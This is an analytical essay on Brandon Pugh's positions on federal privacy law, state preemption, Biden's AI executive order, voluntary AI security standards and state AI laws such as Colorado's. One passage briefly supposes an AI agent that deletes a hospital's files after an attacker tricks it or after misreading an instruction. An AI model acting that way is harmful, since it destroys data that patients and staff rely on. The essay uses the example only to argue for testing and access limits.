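The next serious attempt at a federal law was the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, released as a draft in April 2024. Pugh welcomed the draft because he thought it was clearer than ADPPA about its intent to displace state law, and he liked its requirements for security and for notice of foreign access. He urged all sides to accept provisions they found less than ideal, although he said Congress shouldn't pass a bad bill just to fill the gap.

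That June, he told the House AI task force that AI had made a privacy law more urgent because AI depends on data. Pugh (2024) set five conditions for the law in *House AI Task Force Meeting on Privacy, Transparency, and Identity*. It should cover only privacy and leave specific AI measures to other bills. It should leave room for innovation, including uses of data nobody has thought of yet. It should give consumers rights and show them how companies use their data, and businesses of every size should be able to comply with it. It should also preempt state and local laws on privacy and data security. He also recommended using AI to protect data.

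APRA was already in trouble. Its sponsors had removed civil rights provisions that limited discriminatory uses of data, and by mid-July Miller said the bill seemed "squashed." Like ADPPA, it never reached a full House vote.

### Minimization and AI

Pugh's security argument for privacy law and his support for AI conflicted on data minimization. In 2023 he praised data minimization for reducing the data that adversaries could obtain. In R Street Institute comments to the White House on March 15, 2025, he and Haiman Wong warned against privacy law that would unnecessarily limit AI through measures "such as rigid data-minimization rules."

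The most charitable reading is that he objected to rigid rules, not to minimization itself. His comments to the House working group twelve days later support this. In them, he recommended that Congress consider minimization because data a company never collects is less at risk, and asked only that it be drafted carefully to allow legitimate and unforeseen uses. ADPPA had some of that flexibility. It would have let a company use lawfully held data to improve the product for which the data was collected, which would probably have covered some AI training.

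Still, neither set of comments identified a rule that was too rigid. ADPPA's strictest test applied to sensitive data such as location, and that test would do the most to protect the people at the base. Relaxing it for AI would sacrifice much of the security benefit. Relaxing the rules for ordinary data, such as shopping records, would also carry risk, because AI can infer sensitive facts from such data. Pugh and Wong themselves warned that China could use AI to work out who might be an intelligence asset. If a company keeps old records in case they are useful for a future model, hackers can still steal them. Pugh's position is consistent, but he never said how much security he would give up for better AI.

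### Algorithms in a privacy bill

ADPPA also contained rules on AI, although Pugh later wanted privacy law to leave such rules out. The bill defined a "covered algorithm" to include AI techniques that made or assisted decisions using personal data. It required companies with very large data holdings to assess each year any such algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm. They had to describe its training data and outputs, explain how they would reduce harms such as unfair access to jobs, housing or credit, and send the assessment to the FTC. Developers also had to evaluate any algorithm intended for consequential decisions before it was used.

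Pugh may have backed ADPPA as a compromise without liking every section. None of the four provisions he praised in 2023 concerned algorithms, and he advised accepting some unwelcome terms in APRA. When he addressed the task force, he was describing the law he wanted, so he could ask for more. He also argued on principle that privacy rules should apply to every technology, with separate measures where existing law left gaps.

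There was also a political reason to drop the section. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, opposed APRA partly because he thought it regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights." But civil society groups had prized the section since ADPPA, as Zweifel-Keegan noted in *One step forward for the American Privacy Rights Act* the day after the sponsors released their revised draft.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute rejected this separation at the July 2024 Senate hearing. She argued that discriminatory results often come from earlier choices about data, so a privacy law should cover them. Pugh's separation is reasonable for rules on whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, which Congress could put in another bill. It works badly for rules on which personal data a company may use to train that program, since those are privacy rules. Leaving out the algorithm assessments would do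 little harm to national security, however, because they would barely change what data an adversary could buy or steal.

### Whether preemption lowers protection

California's attorney general and nine others objected in 2022 that ADPPA would set a ceiling on privacy rights rather than a floor, and they wanted states to remain free to respond to new technology. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, sided with them, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation*. Privacy advocates had made the same case for years. The R Street Institute (2021), in a paper published before Pugh arrived, summarized their view that overriding stricter state laws could make data less secure and end useful experiments.

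Pugh replied that a floor would leave companies with a federal law and fifty state variants. He cited an estimate from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, that each additional state law costs a startup $15,000 to $60,000 or more. Given its source, the estimate may be high, but small companies do bear real costs. He added that a well-designed federal law could block state approaches "less friendly to innovation." In saying so, he partly conceded the objection, because critics feared that preemption would remove stricter rules.

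Whether people would lose protection depends on how strong the federal law is. ADPPA would have helped most Americans, since residents of only five states were due to have comprehensive privacy rights in 2023. Many advocates were willing to accept preemption in return for a strong law, as forty-eight public interest groups showed when they urged the House to advance the bill.

Compliance costs are a fair argument for a federal ceiling, but national security isn't. A federal floor would protect a base in a state without a privacy law just as well as a ceiling would, and stricter state laws could reduce the supply of data further. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data, as WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported. Such a ban would directly help people at a base, but a federal ceiling could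 override it. Pugh warned in 2023 that states might impose contradictory security rules, but he gave no example. When one state's rule is merely stricter than another's, a company can comply with both by following the stricter one.

The dispute now centers on the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced on April 22, 2026. The bill came from the working group that Pugh had advised a year earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026), the bill includes data minimization, security duties and a right to opt out of the sale of personal data. It would also preempt almost all state privacy laws, as Pugh had wanted. The group took advice from many sides, so the bill's resemblance to his views doesn't prove that he influenced it.

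StateScoop (2026) reported that a House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill at a June 3 hearing. Hawaii's consumer protection office has objected to the ceiling. *Cartoon Preemption in Federal Privacy Legislation* (Harper, 2026) also criticizes sweeping preemption, from the free-market side, and compares a clause claiming to override every state privacy law to the boasting of the cartoon gunslinger Yosemite Sam.

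Republicans have also begun to cite China in a different argument. Pugh cited it as a reason to limit what companies collect, but the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, defended the 2026 bill by saying, "We're competing with China to innovate," according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

The United States still has no comprehensive privacy law. The bill would need 60 votes to pass the Senate, including some from Democrats, and it will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

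## Federal and state rules for AI

Pugh wanted Congress to pass a privacy law before it wrote laws for AI. On October 25, 2023, he told a panel that a comprehensive privacy bill should be the "first step," according to the R Street Institute's *R Street panelists say enacting a federal privacy law is key*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said a month earlier that Congress didn't need to pass a privacy law before AI bills. Five days after the panel, President Biden issued an executive order on AI.

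Pugh favored voluntary standards over binding rules then and later, but he described Biden's order much more harshly after Trump canceled it. He said little about state AI laws, and the federal privacy law he wanted would probably have left many of them in force.

### Biden's order, before and after its repeal

Pugh and Amy Chang reviewed the order for the R Street Institute in October 2023 and approved of much of it. They called NIST "a proven leader" and supported its new task of writing standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws. They thought federal plans to use AI to search government networks for vulnerabilities could also produce good practices for companies. They also welcomed the voluntary safety commitments the Biden administration had already obtained from AI companies.

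Their concerns were mostly about the duties the order placed on companies. Developers of models that could seriously threaten national security or public health had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected those models. The order required some of this information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president control industry in an emergency. Pugh and Chang said this use of the law "must be carefully scrutinized." They asked which developers had to report, what the penalties were and how the government would protect the information, given its own security lapses. They also worried that deadlines of 90 to 240 days would lead to hasty decisions, but they did not ask for the order to be repealed.

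In March 2025, Pugh and Haiman Wong told the White House that the same order had "imposed heavy-handed regulations on private-sector AI advancement," and welcomed its repeal. Their R Street Institute comments cite the 2023 commentary in a footnote to that sentence, but Pugh and Chang did not make that judgment in the commentary.

Pugh's position on safety changed more. In 2023, Pugh and Chang discussed safety and security together and hoped the United States would take a meaningful part in the global debate on AI. In 2025, Pugh and Wong put "safety" in quotation marks and wrote that such concerns had often served to justify overly cautious policies. But they considered security essential to American success in AI. They wanted the government to promote American security standards abroad and resist foreign attempts to impose restrictive safety measures.

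That distinction is hard to apply in practice. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's files, the hospital has a security problem if an attacker tricked the agent and a safety problem if the agent misunderstood an instruction. The hospital needs much the same protection in both cases, including tests before use and limits on what the agent can access.

Pugh's practical advice changed less than his language. He and Wong still wanted NIST to lead, and they asked for frameworks and toolkits on red-teaming, similar to the standards Biden's order had commissioned. The tone probably changed largely because they were writing to the administration that had just canceled the order. Pugh also had a different co-author each time, so it is unclear which phrases were his.

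### Guidance, open models and liability

Pugh and Wong's alternative relied mainly on guidance. They wanted CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, to write AI security frameworks with the agencies that oversee each industry. An AI system that runs part of a power grid faces different threats from one that reads medical records, so they thought a single set of rules would fit neither well. The frameworks would offer practical advice and "should not serve as compliance exercises."

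Pugh and Wong took the same approach to open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model released in January 2025, had serious security flaws. They opposed blanket bans and cited Microsoft, which had put R1 on isolated servers so that researchers could experiment without exposing sensitive data. Instead of licensing or certification, they proposed a voluntary checklist for developers that included rigorous testing before release and extra safeguards for high-risk uses. But national security limited their support for open models, and they asked the White House to explore "necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek."

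Pugh and Wong's most unusual idea was a liability shield scaled to risk. The developer of a low-risk open model, such as an educational tool, would have broad protection from lawsuits over others' misuse of it, while developers of riskier models would have less. This would help small developers, who can't control what strangers do with their code. They did not say who would rate the risk or what would happen if a user turned a harmless model into a dangerous one.

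A liability shield also gives developers less reason to prevent misuse. It would work better if developers had to follow the checklist to receive it. Twelve days later, Pugh proposed a similar arrangement for data security, with liability waivers for companies that adopt recognized cybersecurity frameworks.

### Pugh and Thierer on state AI laws

Pugh seems to have written only a few sentences about state AI laws. In their comments to the White House, he and Wong complained about the patchwork of state privacy laws and added that AI-specific state and local laws were "only making things worse." In his own letter to the House working group later that month, published by the R Street Institute, he warned of "an impossible patchwork of inconsistent rules and regulations" if state AI bills became law.

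In their priorities paper for the R Street Institute that January, he and Wong had been more favorable to the states. They asked NIST to develop a voluntary framework to help state and local governments deal with AI's security and safety risks, a request that assumes those governments would keep some role. Pugh did not ask Congress to halt state AI laws in any of these documents.

Pugh's March letter left most questions about AI to a separate filing, which Adam Thierer's program submitted a week later. In that filing, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) argued that Congress should either preempt state AI rules that burden interstate commerce or suspend new AI-specific rules, federal as well as state, for a limited time. He argued that this would let small companies grow while lawmakers learned which problems needed new laws. Existing laws on fraud,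 civil rights and unsafe products would still apply. Thierer wanted Congress to do this separately from privacy legislation, which fits Pugh's wish for a bill limited to privacy.

The House passed a ten-year version in May 2025, but it applied only to states and localities. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), supporters renamed it a "temporary pause," cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money before the Senate rejected it.

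After Trump's December 2025 order, the Washington Legal Foundation concluded that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise in Congress. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to provide one in their June 2026 draft, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In July, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill for the most advanced models. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) traces this bill to the June draft. Pugh is not known to have taken a public position on the moratorium or any of these later measures.

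### A small company with a hiring tool

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells software that scores job applicants. Its customers are employers in Colorado, California, New York City and Texas. From January 2027, it and its customers would face four sets of rules:

- **Colorado.** An employer must give notice if the score will materially influence its decision. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the software played, and the applicant may ask how to correct wrong personal data. The software company has disclosure and recordkeeping duties of its own.
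- **California.** The rules cover only businesses of a certain size, such as those with about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers. They apply only if the software substantially replaces a human decision. A covered employer must give notice in advance and, with some exceptions, offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person.
- **New York City.** AI screening tools need an audit. Employers must give notice and let applicants request another process, as described in Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*.
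- **Texas.** A 2025 law mainly confirms that existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the first two in detail and notes that Colorado has no exemption for small organizations. The company also can't avoid Colorado's law by moving, because the law protects anyone an employer considers for an opportunity in the state, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

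Pugh's federal law would have given this company little relief. As he had told the House task force, the law would displace state privacy laws and leave AI measures to other bills. It would probably displace California's rules, because the state issued them under its privacy statute. New York City's audit rule would probably remain in force, since it is about hiring tools and not privacy in general.

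Colorado is the hardest case. Its law applies only to technology that processes personal data, and a court might treat the right to correct that data as a privacy rule. But the duty to explain a rejection concerns the decision itself. Unless Congress wrote the preemption clause very broadly, most of Colorado's law would remain in force.

The federal law would therefore remove the rules least likely to cover a company of 12 people and keep the ones with no exemption for small firms. The law would help the company indirectly if large California employers bought more of its software. Congress would need something closer to Thierer's proposal to remove the AI rules themselves. The 2025 moratorium expressly covered automated decision systems, including those that produce scores, but it exempted rules that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The 2026 draft might remove the company's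 own duties as a developer, but its customers would probably still have to notify applicants.

### How heavy Colorado's law is

Colorado's AI law is now lighter than the version R Street first criticized. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, before the 2024 law had taken effect. The new law drops the broad duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

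Businesses still object. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise isn't binding. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Both points are reasonable, especially for a company too small to have a lawyer on staff. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

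### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Voluntary standards work best when a company that ignores them suffers the damage itself. A bank with a badly secured AI system may lose its own money, so it has good reason to follow NIST's advice, but a developer whose model helps criminals attack other people may lose very little. This is the main weakness of relying on guidance alone, and Pugh and Wong's proposals did not address it.

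Even some opponents of heavy regulation accept a few binding rules. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress could consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group had already complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

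The Trump administration has kept to a voluntary approach. Its June 2026 executive order provides for reviews of powerful models before release, but companies may decline them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and for government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

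Sacks's concern is legitimate, because Anthropic can afford tests that a start-up can't. But that concern is a better argument for exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, than for letting the largest ones decide whether to have their models tested.

### Whether one federal rule is better than many

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the feared conflict among state AI laws had not happened. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states, for example, acted against AI-generated sexual imagery. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law. R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* had predicted that other states would copy it, but Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas greatly narrowed its own.

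Fu and Phillips-Robins thought federal rules made most sense for the development of large models, which developers sell in much the same form everywhere and which may pose national security risks. They thought states were better placed to regulate many uses of AI, such as in housing and insurance, because states know their local markets. Thierer made a similar distinction between development and use, but he would stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination. He would let them punish harmful uses afterward under general laws.

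Pugh's warning has more support now than it had in 2025, because California and Colorado will begin enforcing different definitions in their rules for hiring tools on the same day. A tool that assists a human recruiter may be covered in one state and not the other. This is a real burden, but the company in the example could manage it by designing one notice that satisfies both states and giving every applicant the stronger rights.

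The moratorium also offered no substitute for the state laws, as LawAI objected, and Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress doesn't usually preempt state law without one. For instance, when food companies wanted relief from differing state labeling laws around 1990, Congress wrote strict national rules and let states enforce them. Frazier and Thierer reply that existing laws would still protect people, and that when Congress stopped states from imposing certain internet taxes in 1998, it didn't create a federal tax in their place.

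The tax example is much narrower than a halt to rules on a whole technology. The point about existing law is stronger, since it is illegal for employers to discriminate whether or not they use software. But a rejected applicant who never learns that software scored her can hardly prove that it was biased. Colorado's notice requirement makes existing law easier to use, and a moratorium would have removed that requirement.

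Some defenders of state laws seem open to a federal law, as many privacy advocates were in 2022. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and other state enforcers answered the same House request as Pugh and said they appreciated the working group's interest in a national privacy law.

### Whether strict rules help China

Pugh and Wong argued that the United States shouldn't "hamstring itself" with overly cautious policies while foreign rivals advanced. Thierer made the same argument about state laws, saying a patchwork of them would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot." He cited Europe as evidence, where he believes detailed regulation devastated the digital economy. Europe's technology companies have had other handicaps, such as smaller capital markets and many languages, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from regulation.

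Federal preemption wouldn't necessarily help American companies innovate faster. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to nuclear power and medicine, where critics blame a single federal regulator for slowing innovation. Pugh and Wong argued that strong security would make American AI more trusted around the world, so they accepted that some safeguards help the country compete.

How strong the argument is depends on the rule. Telling a job applicant in Denver that software scored her doesn't slow the training of a new model. Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. That delay could matter a great deal if China is only a few months behind. The plan's supporters need to show that the delay would prevent enough harm to justify the risk of losing ground to China, or that China would accept a similar limit.
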